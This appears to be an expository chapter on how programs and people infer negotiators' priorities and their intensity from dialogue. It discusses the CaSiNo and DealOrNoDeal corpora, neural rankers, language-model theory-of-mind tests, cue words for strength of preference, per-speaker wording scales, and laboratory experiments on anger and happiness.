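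Earlier programs needed people to label each statement of preference and each offer so they could count how often each issue came up. The ranker learns from the messages themselves. Its utterance encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, turns each message into a list of 768 numbers. The encoder is either BERT or the somewhat better RoBERTa. A marker in front of each message shows who wrote it, because the prediction depends on whether "I need water" came from Ana or Ben.

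A message often makes sense only in context. In his last message, Ben says only that the trade seems alright, which is uninformative without the offer before it. A dialogue encoder therefore combines each message with the earlier ones. It masks all later messages, so a prediction after Ben's second message can't use his third. The last part of the network converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each issue. Sorting the issues by score gives the predicted order.

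During training, the researchers compare the scores with the true order one pair of issues at a time. The penalty for a pair is

loss = max(0, 0.3 − (score of the issue that truly ranks higher − score of the other))

For example, Ben's true order is food, firewood, water. Suppose that after his first message, in which he asks for firewood, the ranker gives firewood 0.6, food 0.5 and water 0.4. Food should score at least 0.3 above firewood but scores 0.1 below it, so that pair adds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the loss. Food is above water by only 0.1, which adds 0.2. Firewood is above water by 0.2, which adds 0.1, for a total of 0.7. If the scores were 0.8 for food, 0.5 for firewood and 0.2 for water, the loss would be zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over many dialogues.

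If Chawla and colleagues had treated the six possible orders as six unrelated answers, a prediction with two neighbouring issues swapped would have counted as just as wrong as a complete reversal. The network would then have learned less from predictions that were almost right.

The three scores don't estimate issue weights. The loss is zero once every gap reaches 0.3, so scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have the same loss as scores of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.05. The required gap is also the same for all speakers. If Ben's weights for food, water and firewood were 10, 1 and 1.5 instead of 5, 3 and 4, his priority order would be the same, and so would the loss for any given set of scores.

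### Borrowed training data

A thousand dialogues is not much data for training this kind of network, so the researchers adapted two other sources. One was the arguments that the campers had prepared before negotiating. The researchers combined two arguments by the same person, such as Ben's reason for wanting food and his reason for not needing water, into a short artificial dialogue. The true order is known only for those two issues, so training leaves out the third issue's score.

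They paired top-priority and middle-priority arguments with low-priority ones, but left out pairs of top and middle arguments because they saw no difference when they read them. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer intensity from such arguments. People wrote much the same things about an issue worth 5 points as about one worth 4, and a difference became visible only when one of the issues was the lowest priority.

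The other source was DealOrNoDeal. The researchers kept only dialogues with at least four messages and different values for all three items, which left 4,074 for training. They replaced books with food, hats with water and balls with firewood in the text, then added the altered dialogues to the training set. These dialogues consist mostly of offers, so they help train the ranker to infer a priority order from who asks for what.

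### Ways of scoring a prediction

Exact match accuracy, the main measure, is the share of cases in which the whole predicted order is correct. Three issues have six possible orders, so random guessing should succeed about one time in six. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted top priority is correct, and the top priority is sometimes all a negotiator needs to know.

NDCG@3, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over three places, comes from research on search engines and gives partial credit. In its usual form, it divides the value of the issue in each predicted place by a number that grows with the place:

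DCG = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4

Here r₁ is the true value of the issue that the program ranks first, and so on. Chawla and colleagues use the values 5, 4 and 3, so the correct order scores 5 + 2.52 + 1.5 = 9.02. Swapping the last two issues lowers the score to 8.89, and swapping the first two lowers it to 8.65, a drop nearly three times as large. A complete reversal scores 8.02. The published scores run from 0 to 100 and random orders average about 48, so the researchers presumably rescaled the scores to put a complete reversal near zero.

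All three measures can be applied after any number of messages. Here k is the number of the other camper's messages that the program has read, and most published results are for k = 5, which covers nearly everything that camper writes. The k-penalty version averages the results from k = 1 to k = 5 and gives more weight to the early ones. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) gives the weights as 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. A program that recognises the right order only after the fifth message gets little credit, which seems reasonable because the negotiation is almost over by then.

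### What the ranker achieved

These results from Chawla and colleagues are percentages, except for NDCG@3. They tested each program five times, each time on dialogues from a different part of the collection that they had held back from training.

| Program | Exact match, k = 5 | Top-1, k = 5 | NDCG@3, k = 5 | Exact match, k-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16.5 | 32.5 | 48.5 | 16.6 |
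| Bag of words | 28.5 | 53.4 | 65.5 | 27.7 |
| Ranker trained on DealOrNoDeal only | 45.2 | 68.1 | 77.0 | 37.7 |
| Ranker trained on campsite dialogues only | 60.1 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 46.6 |
| Ranker trained on all three sources | 63.6 | 82.8 | 87.6 | 48.7 |

The bag-of-words program uses only the frequency of each of the 500 most common words, ignoring their sequence and who is answering whom. Its score of 28.5% shows that mentioning an issue often is weak evidence of wanting it. The ranker trained on negotiations over hats, without any campsite dialogues, scored much higher, at 45.2%, which suggests that offers alone reveal a lot about a negotiator's priority order.

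Adding the borrowed data to the campsite dialogues raised exact match by 3.5 points. This is about the size of the standard deviation across the five tests, so the gain is uncertain when campsite data are plentiful. The evidence for a gain is stronger when campsite data are scarce, because a ranker trained on the borrowed data and half of the campsite dialogues matched one trained on all the campsite dialogues.

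The best ranker named the wrong top priority in about 17% of cases. In another 19%, more than half of its errors, it got the top priority right but swapped the other two. Such a swap matters little in the campsite negotiations because the two issues differ by only one point per package.

One of the paper's authors read 100 of the dialogues and predicted the orders herself, to see how much the ranker could improve. After five messages, she was right in 75% of cases and the ranker in 66%. When she was unsure, she could name several orders, and the researchers picked one at random. Her result is a rough benchmark because she was only one person and knew the collection well, but it suggests that about a quarter of the conversations don't contain enough information for a careful reader to work out the full order.

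Some of the errors were unavoidable. Campers who spend their first messages on small talk reveal nothing about their priorities, and others talk so much about their top priority that the rest of their ranking remains unclear. Unlike the expert, the ranker also struggled with long messages in which a camper revealed a preference indirectly while responding to the other, and with campers who gave up an item they valued because they felt sorry for the other person. Such an offer makes the item seem less important to the camper than it is, and the reason for it is clear only from the surrounding conversation.

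The ranker was also more accurate when the two campers had similar priorities. After five messages, it was right in 68.8% of dialogues with low integrative potential and 60.3% of those with high potential. Chawla and colleagues had expected this, because campers who want the same things compete harder and so state their needs and make offers more often. Another explanation may be that if Ana and Ben have the same ranking, a program that sometimes confuses her statements with his will still get his order right.

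Whatever the reason, the ranker does worst where its predictions are most valuable, with the campers who have the most to gain from trading.

### Later language models

These results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what programs can do. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is far smaller than current language models, which people can ask about a dialogue without first training them for the task.

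*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used 395 CaSiNo dialogues to test language models on theory of mind (ToM), the ability to infer what other people want, believe and intend. Five graduate students read each dialogue one round at a time and recorded what each camper had so far revealed about their ranking, with "Not Given" as a possible answer. The models had to answer the same questions, and also say what each camper would believe about the other's ranking and what each message was meant to achieve.

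The correct answer here is the priority order that can be inferred from the conversation so far, which may differ from the order on the camper's private sheet. In one dialogue, a camper says he really needs food and asks for three packages of firewood, two of food and one of water. The students recorded food as his top priority. In the next round he lowers his request to one package of food but still wants all the firewood, and the students moved firewood to the top, although his sheet had not changed. He may have been revealing his true order, or he may have conceded some food to get a deal.

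The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the complete ranking correctly in 62.8% of cases, and in 63.3% when prompted to think step by step. It scored 58.2% on what each camper would believe about the other. Three computer science students scored 91.1% on both tasks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 30.3% at best. GPT-4 trailed the students by more over whole conversations, getting every round right in 17.7% of the dialogues, compared with 75.4% for the students.

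GPT-4's result is close to the ranker's 63.6%, but the two aren't comparable because the ranker had to predict the sheet and could not answer "Not Given". Human readers largely agree about what a camper has revealed, but the expert recovered the sheet only three times out of four. The readers and tests were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the main obstacle is what people leave unsaid.

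GPT-4's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Chan and colleagues asked for the full ranking as a single answer, it was right 20.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 40.0% when they asked about the top, middle and lowest priority in separate prompts, and to 62.8% when they put all three questions in one prompt. With separate prompts, the model could correctly name water as the highest priority and food as the lowest, yet answer that there was no information about the middle one, although only firewood was left. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect poorly designed questions as much as a failure to infer the camper's priorities. All the models often named an item before the conversation had revealed anything about priorities, which in a real negotiation would mean acting on a guess.

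*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated part of NegotiationToM into Chinese, German, French and Japanese and tested ten models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, again requiring the complete ranking to be correct. Most models did better in some languages than in others, although the campers' preferences were the same in every language. *BEDA* (2025) presents a program that plays the campsite game. It scores the program's estimates of the other side's priorities more leniently, by the share of the three pairs of issues that are in the right order. A program that swaps Ben's food and firewood gets two of the three pairs right, but would score zero under exact match.

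On the original task of predicting the private sheet, Cui and Lin report a k-penalty exact match of 53.8% for an 8-billion-parameter language model that they trained on campsite dialogues. The 2022 ranker scored 48.7%, and a 70-billion-parameter model that they only prompted scored 37.3%. Training on the task evidently helps more than size alone. But the larger model was Llama 3.3 from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

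Knowing the other side's priority order does not necessarily lead to better deals. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small language model to negotiate on a user's behalf in six settings, including the campsite game and DealOrNoDeal. In one version of the training, the model writes down what the other side seems to want, chooses its action and predicts how the other side will respond. Learning from these complete notes produced better results in every negotiation game than learning from the actions alone. However, accuracy in predicting the other side's next move was associated with better outcomes, while accuracy about its preferences was not.

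The campsite scale may be part of the reason. Mistaking Ben's second priority for his first causes an error of one point per package, which a skilled bargainer can easily make up elsewhere. The game is therefore weak evidence that preferences matter little in negotiation generally. Hua and colleagues also report that when newer models played the campsite game, GPT-5.5 reached an average utility of 0.559, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were all between 0.488 and 0.499. These figures measure how well each model does for its own side, not how accurately it understands the other.

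### Why these scores measure order and not intensity

All campers have the same 5, 4, 3 scale, so a program that predicted every priority order perfectly would also recover everyone's weights. This is true only because the game's rules allow six kinds of camper, one for each order, with no difference in intensity between campers who share an order.

To test whether a program can infer intensity, researchers would need people who have the same priority order but different weights. They could give half of the campers 5, 4 and 3 points a package and the other half 8, 3 and 1, and ask the program to tell the two groups apart. In CaSiNo, every camper has the weights 5, 4 and 3, so a program could score 100%, including on top-1 accuracy and the pairwise measure, without inferring how strongly people care. NDCG@3 uses these weights, but only to decide how bad each mistake in the order is.

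The programs can still learn from strong language, since a camper who "badly" needs firewood probably ranks it high. But the top issue is worth 2 points more than the bottom one to every camper, so differences in how forcefully two campers speak must come from something other than the size of that gap, such as temperament or tactics. A program trained on these dialogues therefore can't learn that stronger words go with a larger gap, even if they do outside the game.

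A program's confidence in a negotiator's priority order does not measure how strong the preferences are. If a camper calmly writes that food comes first and water second, a good program should be almost certain of the order, even though the camper may be close to indifferent between them. Another camper may care enormously about food and hide it well, which would leave the program unsure. A program can be 95% certain that food matters more than water when the weights are 5 and 4, or when they are 10 and 1.

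Exact match also treats all mistakes alike. For the intense Ben, with weights of 10, 1 and 1, swapping water and firewood would make no difference, while swapping food and water would misstate the value of each by 9 points a package. A mediator would care a great deal about this difference. The problem is mild at the campsite, where swapping two issues misstates their values by at most 2 points a package.

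The values in DealOrNoDeal do vary, so a program could try to determine whether the book is worth 8 points to someone or only 3. But the 2022 ranker uses only the order of the values, and it discards dialogues in which two items are worth the same. It gives the same label to all four players who rank the book first, the hats second and the balls third, although they disagree about whether to give up the book for both hats. Cui and Lin also tried their method on DealOrNoDeal and kept only the cases with a strict order. They say they don't claim human preferences are purely ordinal, and suggest that work on larger problems could use continuous weights.

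Players in DealOrNoDeal hardly explain themselves, so a program that recovered their exact values would have to infer them mostly from offers. It also couldn't show that one player cares more than the other, because the items are worth a total of 10 points to each player. In CaSiNo, people talk at length about why they want things, but the weights never vary. A corpus for studying how talk reveals intensity would ideally combine CaSiNo's conversations with DealOrNoDeal's varying values.

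### From assigned priorities to real disputes

The campers' priorities were assigned at random, so a program can predict them better than chance only by using the conversation. If most campers had ranked food first, a program could have scored well by always predicting food.

In a real dispute, a mediator who knows that one tenant has small children and the other works nights can legitimately use those facts to guess a lot about their priorities before either speaks. Programs trained on CaSiNo can't learn to use such knowledge, because nothing about a participant's life affects the priorities they are assigned, so in this respect the test may be harder than predicting priorities in a real dispute.

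Predicting the campers' priorities is easier in most other respects. They know their exact ranking, have written down reasons for it and have just watched a video with instructions to discuss their preferences. They agree on what the three issues are, and no two issues are equally important to them, so there are only six possible orders. Five issues would have 120, and the ten issues in the Panama Canal negotiations have more than 3.6 million.

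Participants also had little at stake, since a package of their top item earned them about 17 cents more than a package of their lowest. Someone who writes that their children will freeze without firewood is making an argument in a game, and may make it as readily for an issue worth 3 points as for one worth 5. People whose children are actually cold might express themselves quite differently, and we can't learn how from these collections.

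Priorities in both collections also stay the same throughout the negotiation, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in the real world. Fixed priorities make inference simpler, because everything a camper says, early or late, is evidence about the same priorities. A camper who stops asking for food must be conceding or using a tactic, since their priorities can't have changed. But a car buyer who insisted on delivery in June and then stops mentioning the date may be conceding, or the date may no longer matter to them.

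## Language analysis: which words and arguments signal strength of preference

The 2022 ranker turns whole messages into numbers, so its predictions don't show which words influenced them. Other researchers have studied what specific wording, such as "need" or "plenty to spare", reveals about a speaker's preferences. Ana and Ben's conversation contains most of the usual cues, and we know both campers' true rankings, so we can check how well each cue would have predicted them. This can show how a cue misleads, but one conversation isn't enough to establish that a cue is reliable.

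### Needing, wanting and how much

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2012), in *Preference Extraction From Negotiation Dialogues*, studied 35 conversations about scheduling a meeting and 21 about booking rooms, flights or taxis. They treat "I prefer X", "let's X" and "we need X" all as simple statements of preference. Questions can also express a preference, since someone who asks whether we can meet next week probably wants to. They wanted to rank the options and say they did not want numerical values, so the speaker's choice of verb didn't matter to them.

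"Need" is a stronger word than "want" because it implies that going without would do some harm. A negotiator who only wants something can therefore say "need" to make the preference seem more intense. In NegotiationToM, a camper who said he really needed food went on to ask for more firewood than food.

Degree modifiers such as "badly", "very" and "a little" seem closer to a measure of intensity. One camper wrote that they "would badly need to have more firewood". Ben called water "a little important", and it was his lowest priority. Ana would "much rather" have water than firewood; water was her highest priority and firewood her lowest.

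Absolute terms such as "must" and "essential" were a worse guide to priorities in this conversation, even though they sound stronger. Ana called only food essential, and it was her second priority. Such words also express the highest degree of need, so a camper who calls both food and water essential has not said which matters more.

Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish opinions from preferences. If I say that a film is not bad, I have judged it on its own, and you don't know whether I would rather see another one. "Food is essential" is also an opinion. "We would much rather have water" expresses a preference because it compares two things, so it shows which one the speaker ranks higher and suggests by how much.

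### Reasons and other people's needs

Most campers gave reasons for what they wanted. Chawla and colleagues sort the arguments that people prepared for CaSiNo into personal care (such as needing to keep warm because of arthritis), recreation, group needs, and emergencies. Since the rankings were random, the quality of a reason depended on what the person could think of. A detailed medical reason therefore did not necessarily signal a stronger preference than a wish for a bigger fire, even though it sounds weightier.

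Ana and Ben prepared nearly the same argument for food. It was Ben's top priority, and he wrote that it "really increases everyones morale". It was Ana's second priority, and she wrote that it was "a good mood booster". She called food essential to her group's morale only after Ben asked for all of it during the negotiation. Food was worth 4 points to her throughout. Her wording became stronger because she was about to lose the food, so a listener who judged her preference by her strongest phrase would partly have been measuring her reaction to Ben's demand.

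Chawla and colleagues also tested how well their ranker could order pairs of prepared arguments like those in its training data. The best version of the ranker put the right argument first in 78.9% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for random scores. It still got about one pair in five wrong, although the test should be easy because one argument favours having the item and the other explains why the person can do without it.

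Campers often spoke for other people too, as in "we got kids on this trip, they need food too". Such appeals may reflect high stakes, but Chawla and colleagues class them as competitive, in line with earlier research on people who bargain on behalf of others. Campers who made more of them tended to be less satisfied and to like the other camper less. The appeals were also associated with lower joint points for the pair (a correlation of −0.176). Talking about one's own needs had no significant correlation with either camper's points. These correlations don't establish that the appeals caused worse outcomes, since a difficult negotiation may lead people to bring up their children.

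### Repetition and order of mention

It seems natural that people talk most about what they care about most, and repetition does help to identify what a preference is about. In the scheduling conversations, Cadilhac and colleagues trained a program to pick out phrases that name an option someone has a preference about. When the program could also use whether a phrase occurred at least twice, it found 83.1% of these phrases, up from 75.4%, although a few more of its picks were wrong. Repetition doesn't show whether the speaker is for or against the option, since a busy person may mention Friday several times to rule it out.

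At the campsite, how often the negotiators mentioned an item was a poor guide to how much they wanted it. Ana used the word "food" five times, "water" twice and "firewood" once, although water was her top priority. Ben used "food" and "water" three times each and "firewood" twice, although water was his lowest priority. They talked about food because they both wanted it. Ben put up little resistance to Ana's claim to the water, so she had no reason to repeat it. The bag-of-words ranker only counts words, which may be part of why it did so poorly.

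The order in which people mention issues is no more reliable a sign of their priorities, as Ben's opening request for firewood showed. People may open with their top priority, with something they expect to get easily, or simply with an answer to the question they were asked.

### Saying what one can do without

A negotiator who says "we have plenty of water to spare" weakens their own bargaining position, because the other side now knows it can get the water by conceding little in return. People have less reason to invent such a statement than to invent a need, which should make it better evidence. Ana truthfully told Ben early on that her group did not care much for fires. When she refused to give up all the food, he reminded her of this and asked for all the firewood.

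These statements show which item someone ranks lowest, which is half of what a trade requires, but they are poor evidence of how little the person values it. Ana's prepared argument described firewood as unnecessary to her group, but a package of firewood was worth 3 points to her, compared with 5 for a package of water. Anyone who took her literally would have given firewood a weight near zero and expected her to give up three packages for almost nothing in return.

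### Labelling the cues in CaSiNo

Chawla and colleagues had three expert annotators label the 4,615 messages in 396 of the campsite dialogues. Three of the nine labels are about the speaker's own preferences. Self-Need marks an argument that the speaker personally needs an item, Other-Need marks an argument that somebody else needs it, and No-Need marks a statement that the speaker doesn't need it. A message can have several labels.

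The table below shows the annotators' agreement on each label as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns show how well programs detected the labels, measured by F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For example, a program that finds 46% of the true cases and is right in 46% of its detections would score 46.

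| Label | Messages | Agreement | F1, word counts | F1, best program overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Need | 964 | 0.75 | 57.2 | 75.2 |
| Other-Need | 409 | 0.89 | 43.2 | 78.8 |
| No-Need | 196 | 0.77 | 17.5 | 46.2 |

The agreement figures come from only ten dialogues with about 120 messages. At the usual rate, ten dialogues would contain about five No-Need messages, so the 0.77 is a very rough estimate.

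The best program's F1 score was lower for No-Need than for any of the other six labels. One reason is that only about one message in 24 has the label. A separate BERT network trained to detect it scored 16.4, slightly below simple word counts. The score rose to 36.4 when a single network learned all seven labels together, and to 46.2 when the researchers also trained that network on the unlabelled dialogues and showed it every labelled message twice. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because questions about the other side's preferences are only about twice as common, and the same program detected them with an F1 of 81.8. Those questions tend to sound alike, whereas there are many ways to say that one has enough of something, and a lot of them contain no negative word. The low score matters because a negotiator looking for a trade would most like to know what the other side can spare.

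The labels don't record how strong a preference is, so "I would badly need more firewood" and "I think I would like some firewood" both count as Self-Need. They also mark only arguments, not every expression of preference, so they miss some of the most informative phrases. Ana's message about preferring water to firewood has the No-Need label for the firewood but no Self-Need label for the water. The annotators marked Ben's message calling water "a little important" only as an attempt at coordination. A program could therefore reproduce the labels perfectly and still be unable to tell a strong preference from a weak one.

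### What the ranker attends to

The 2022 ranker was trained without these labels, but Chawla and colleagues used them afterwards to see which messages it had drawn on. When the dialogue encoder processes a message, it gives a weight to that message and to each earlier one, and mixes their contents in those proportions. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. Messages with a Self-Need, Other-Need or No-Need label received an average weight of 0.30, offers 0.27 and all other messages 0.08.

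The ranker gave a typical preference statement nearly four times as much attention as a greeting or a remark about the weather, although no one had specified that it should. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that it had learned sensibly, which seems about right. Their categories were approximate. They counted a message as an offer if it contained at least three expressions from a list that included "food", "water", "firewood", the numbers up to three, "what if" and "you get", so a complaint that mentions all three items counts as an offer. Ben's "a little important" message mentions only two and has no need label, so it is grouped with the other messages, although it contains the clearest hint about his lowest priority.

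Attention also doesn't show whether a message raised or lowered an issue's score. "We have plenty of water" and "we badly need water" could receive the same attention, although the first should lower water's score and the second should raise it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because later parts of the network may make little use of the encoder's output. Since the attention weights apply to whole messages, they can't show whether the word "badly" made any difference. Deleting the word and checking whether water's score falls would be a more direct test, but it would only show that the word helps the ranker predict the order.

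### Counting statements and writing rules

Before researchers trained neural networks on whole dialogues, they used explicit counts and rules. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2015), in *Opponent Modeling for Virtual Human Negotiators*, inferred priorities from how often negotiators expressed a preference for each issue or asked for it in an offer. Their data came from face-to-face negotiations over lamps, a painting and crates of records. Annotators had rewritten the transcripts in standard sentences such as "I like this item best". According to Gratch and colleagues, these simple methods were fairly accurate, but techniques designed for negotiations between computer programs did poorly on human data.

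Ana's case shows why it helps to count offers as well as statements. Suppose we use a crude score that adds a point for each statement in favour of an issue and subtracts one for each statement against it. Food gets two points, because she called it essential and asked for one more package. Water gets one, and firewood gets minus one. This wrongly ranks food first. But the deal she spelled out near the end gave her three packages of water, one of food and no firewood, which matches her true order.

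Offers can also be misleading. In the same face-to-face negotiations, the painting was worth nothing to one of the two players. When both players were human, that player got it 83% of the time, often after fighting for it and giving up something more valuable to keep an even split of three objects each. Someone counting requests would have concluded that these players wanted the painting for its own sake.

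Counts are also an unreliable measure of how much more someone values one issue than another. Someone who makes four statements in favour of food and two in favour of water may not value food twice as much, because the other side may just have kept asking about food. A longer conversation would have produced larger counts from the same preferences. Unlike the 2022 ranker, the method also needs hand-made labels, which a program talking to a new person doesn't have.

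*Detecting User's Likes and Dislikes for a Virtual Negotiating Agent* (Langlet and Clavel, 2018) presents rules that parse what a person says and extract likes and dislikes. An earlier system of this kind, described in *Improving social relationships in face-to-face human-agent interactions* (Langlet and Clavel, 2015), builds up the meaning of a sentence from its grammatical parts. It analyzes the person's reply together with the program's previous utterance, because "not really" can be recognized as a dislike only if the question is known. With rules, anyone can see why the system reached its conclusion. But these rules identify only whether a person likes or dislikes something, and two people who both like firewood may differ greatly in what they would give up for it.

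Human beginners rely on words even more than these programs do. Johnson and Gratch observe in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* that novices concentrate on explicit statements, such as a stated preference for apples over bananas, and discount what the other side's offers imply. *An Intelligent Tutoring System's Approach for Negotiation Training* (Johnson, 2021) lists this among the common mistakes that a tutoring program should detect.

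### Scoring how strong a phrase sounds

To get from words to numbers, one first needs a score for the strength of the wording. Asking people to rate phrases from 1 to 10 works badly if one reader's 7 is another's 5. Best-worst scaling avoids this by asking only for choices. A reader sees four phrases, perhaps "firewood would be nice", "we'd like some firewood", "I badly need firewood" and "we must have firewood", and picks the strongest and the weakest. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between the four phrases. After many readers have judged many sets of four, each phrase gets the score

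score = (times chosen as strongest − times chosen as weakest) ÷ times shown

A phrase that appeared in eight sets, and was the strongest in six and the weakest in none, would score 0.75. Computational linguists have used this method to score the intensity of emotion in words and social media posts. They did not develop it on negotiations, where people have a motive to overstate or understate how much they want something.

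Work on degree modifiers, also mostly from outside negotiation, explains why even a reliable score isn't enough. Words like "very" place something on a scale relative to a standard that depends on context, so a tall child can be shorter than a short basketball player. Similarly, "badly" places a need well above what the speaker regards as an ordinary need. Readers can agree on how strong "I badly need firewood" sounds without knowing what the writer regards as ordinary.

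### Each speaker's own scale

Suppose that we can score the wording perfectly and that every speaker is honest. Suppose too that the strength of a person's wording about an issue, s, rises in a straight line with the issue's weight, w:

s = a + b·w

Here a is how strongly the person talks about something that hardly matters to them, and b, which is positive, is how much stronger their wording becomes with each extra point of weight. Both numbers are peculiar to the speaker. Take a plain speaker with a = 1 and b = 0.5, and an emphatic one with a = 2 and b = 1.5, and let both have weights on a common scale, such as cents per package:

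| Issue | Plain speaker's weight | Plain speaker's wording | Emphatic speaker's weight | Emphatic speaker's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Middle | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

The plain speaker gives the top issue a weight of 8 and the emphatic speaker gives it 5, yet a listener who compared the two would conclude that the emphatic speaker cares far more about it. The emphatic speaker sounds keener even on the lowest-priority issue than the plain speaker does on the top one.

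Within one speaker, the wording is more informative. It gives the order correctly, and because a drops out when we subtract one score from another and b drops out when we divide, it also gives the ratio of the gaps:

(s₁ − s₂) / (s₂ − s₃) = (w₁ − w₂) / (w₂ − w₃)

For the plain speaker, the gaps in wording are 2.5 and 1, and the gaps in weight are 5 and 2, so both pairs have a ratio of 2.5. For the emphatic speaker, both ratios are 1. These ratios are cardinal information that a ranking doesn't contain.

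It still doesn't give the weights. The emphatic speaker, whose weights are 5, 4 and 3, has scores of 9.5, 8 and 6.5. Someone with weights of 7, 4 and 1 would have the same scores if their a were 6 and their b were 0.5. Both sets of weights add up to 12, so giving everybody the same total doesn't tell them apart. If this person traded one package of their top issue for two of their lowest, they would gain one point with the first set of weights and lose five with the second.

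The ratio of the gaps is enough to show which of two bundles a speaker prefers when both contain the same number of packages, because the constant a then adds the same amount to each side. For example, the plain speaker prefers one package of the top issue and one of the lowest to two of the middle one, by 9 points to 6, and the wording scores give the same answer, 6.5 to 5. When the numbers are unequal, a is added more times to one side. One package of the top issue is worth 8 points to the plain speaker and two of the middle one are worth 6, yet the wording scores are tied at 5. The mediator faced this problem in choosing between the mixed split and the trade, because Ben would have received five packages in one and three in the other. The wording scores could not have settled that choice even if the talk had been perfectly honest and perfectly scored.

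The strength of a speaker's wording probably doesn't rise in a straight line with the weight they give an issue. An emphatic speaker soon runs out of stronger words, so a weight of 10 may sound no different from a weight of 7. Some issues are also easier to dramatise than others. If thirst always sounds more urgent than a small fire, wording about water might score 2 points too high. A plain speaker whose lowest issue is water would then score 3.5 on it instead of 1.5, which is above the 2.5 for their middle issue, and we would get the order wrong. Small scoring errors matter as well. Scoring the plain speaker's wording about the lowest issue as 2 instead of 1.5 doubles the ratio of the gaps from 2.5 to 5.

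People may change scales even within a conversation, as Ana's shift from "mood booster" to "essential" suggests. Chawla and colleagues found that the more often one camper argued from personal need, the more often the other did, with a correlation of 0.355. Some of this correlation may arise because both campers wanted the same things, but if people also match each other's style, a and b depend partly on the other negotiator.

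The words and arguments that signal a strong preference may also depend on gender, personality and culture. CaSiNo can't show much about culture, because all its participants were in the United States. Chawla and colleagues recorded each person's gender, age and scores on a personality test, but left the analysis of these traits for later work. Because every participant had the same weights of 5, 4 and 3, that analysis could only show who talks about them more emphatically.

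To work out a and b for a particular person, a listener needs evidence of that person's weights that doesn't depend on wording. In the example of the emphatic speaker, one honest answer to the offer of two packages for one would be enough to tell the two sets of weights apart. It would not show whether that person cares more than the plain speaker, because multiplying all of someone's weights by ten and dividing b by ten leaves every word and choice the same.

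## Laboratory experiments: emotional expressions as evidence of priorities

People who would never tell the other side what matters most to them may still show it by getting angry. Suppose Ana asks Ben for two of the three packages of food and two of the three of firewood. He gets angry about the food but cheerfully discusses the firewood. Anger usually arises when something blocks a person's goals, so Ana could reasonably conclude that food matters more to Ben than firewood.

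Because she is comparing two of Ben's own reactions, it matters less that some people get angry more easily than others. But she learns only which of the two issues matters more to him. Ben might react the same way whether food was worth slightly more to him than firewood or ten times as much.

His cheerfulness is also harder to interpret than his anger. He may be cheerful because firewood hardly matters to him, or because he wanted only one package and is about to get it. Pietroni and colleagues acknowledge both readings and ran two experiments to find out what people conclude from such reactions.

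### Anger and happiness about two issues

In one experiment, 98 students at the University of Amsterdam each played a seller of computers. The price was fixed, so they negotiated the quality of the hard disk and the monitor with a buyer, who was really a computer program. Each issue had nine levels. Every step up was worth 4 points to the seller on the hard disk and 2 on the monitor, so the hard disk was the seller's priority. Sellers knew only that the buyer's payoffs differed from their own.

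After each of the seller's first three offers, the program sent a message that expressed anger or happiness about each issue. In one version, the buyer was happy with the hard disk offer but said "the monitor offer makes me really angry". The program also asked every seller for a better offer, so even a happy buyer never seemed ready to settle. The messages followed a script regardless of what the seller had offered.

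Afterwards, the sellers answered four questions about which issue mattered more to the buyer, on a scale from 1 (the monitor) to 7 (the hard disk). A high score means the seller thought the buyer shared the seller's own priority, which is the fixed-pie assumption. The researchers also recorded the level, from 1 to 9, that the sellers demanded on each issue.

| Buyer's reaction to the hard disk and monitor offers | Issue thought to matter more to the buyer | Demand on hard disk | Demand on monitor | Difference |
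|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry about both | 5.00 | 7.34 | 6.57 | 0.77 |
| Angry about hard disk, happy about monitor | 6.37 | 6.12 | 7.41 | −1.29 |
| Happy about hard disk, angry about monitor | 2.23 | 7.87 | 6.22 | 1.65 |
| Happy about both | 5.18 | 8.10 | 7.20 | 0.90 |

When the buyer reacted to both issues in the same way, sellers leaned towards thinking that the hard disk was the buyer's priority, as it was their own. When the buyer expressed anger about the monitor and happiness about the hard disk, sellers instead thought the monitor was the buyer's priority and concentrated their demands on the hard disk. Sellers who saw the opposite reactions demanded more on the monitor than on the hard disk, although a step on the hard disk was worth twice as much to them.

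These effects are large. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the beliefs of sellers who saw the two mixed patterns differed by about 2.8 standard deviations. The paper gives no effect size for the demands in this experiment, but its test statistics imply that the buyer's emotions explain about 40% of the variation in the last column.

Some of the other statistics are hard to reconcile with each other. Pietroni and colleagues report t values of 18.32 and 27.95 for the beliefs. A t value measures the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty. With about 25 sellers in each group, the reported means and standard deviations imply t values of about 7 and 3. The effects would still be statistically significant, but the reported t values make them look much more certain than they are.

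### How much the sellers inferred

The researchers also asked sellers to estimate how many points each level was worth to the buyer. These estimates could have shown whether people infer intensity from anger, because a seller who thought the monitor mattered slightly more to the buyer than the hard disk would give different numbers from one who thought it mattered ten times as much. But they reported only an index of how far the estimates departed from completely opposed interests. The index averaged 41 when the buyer was happy about the hard disk and angry about the monitor, and 6 when these emotions were reversed.

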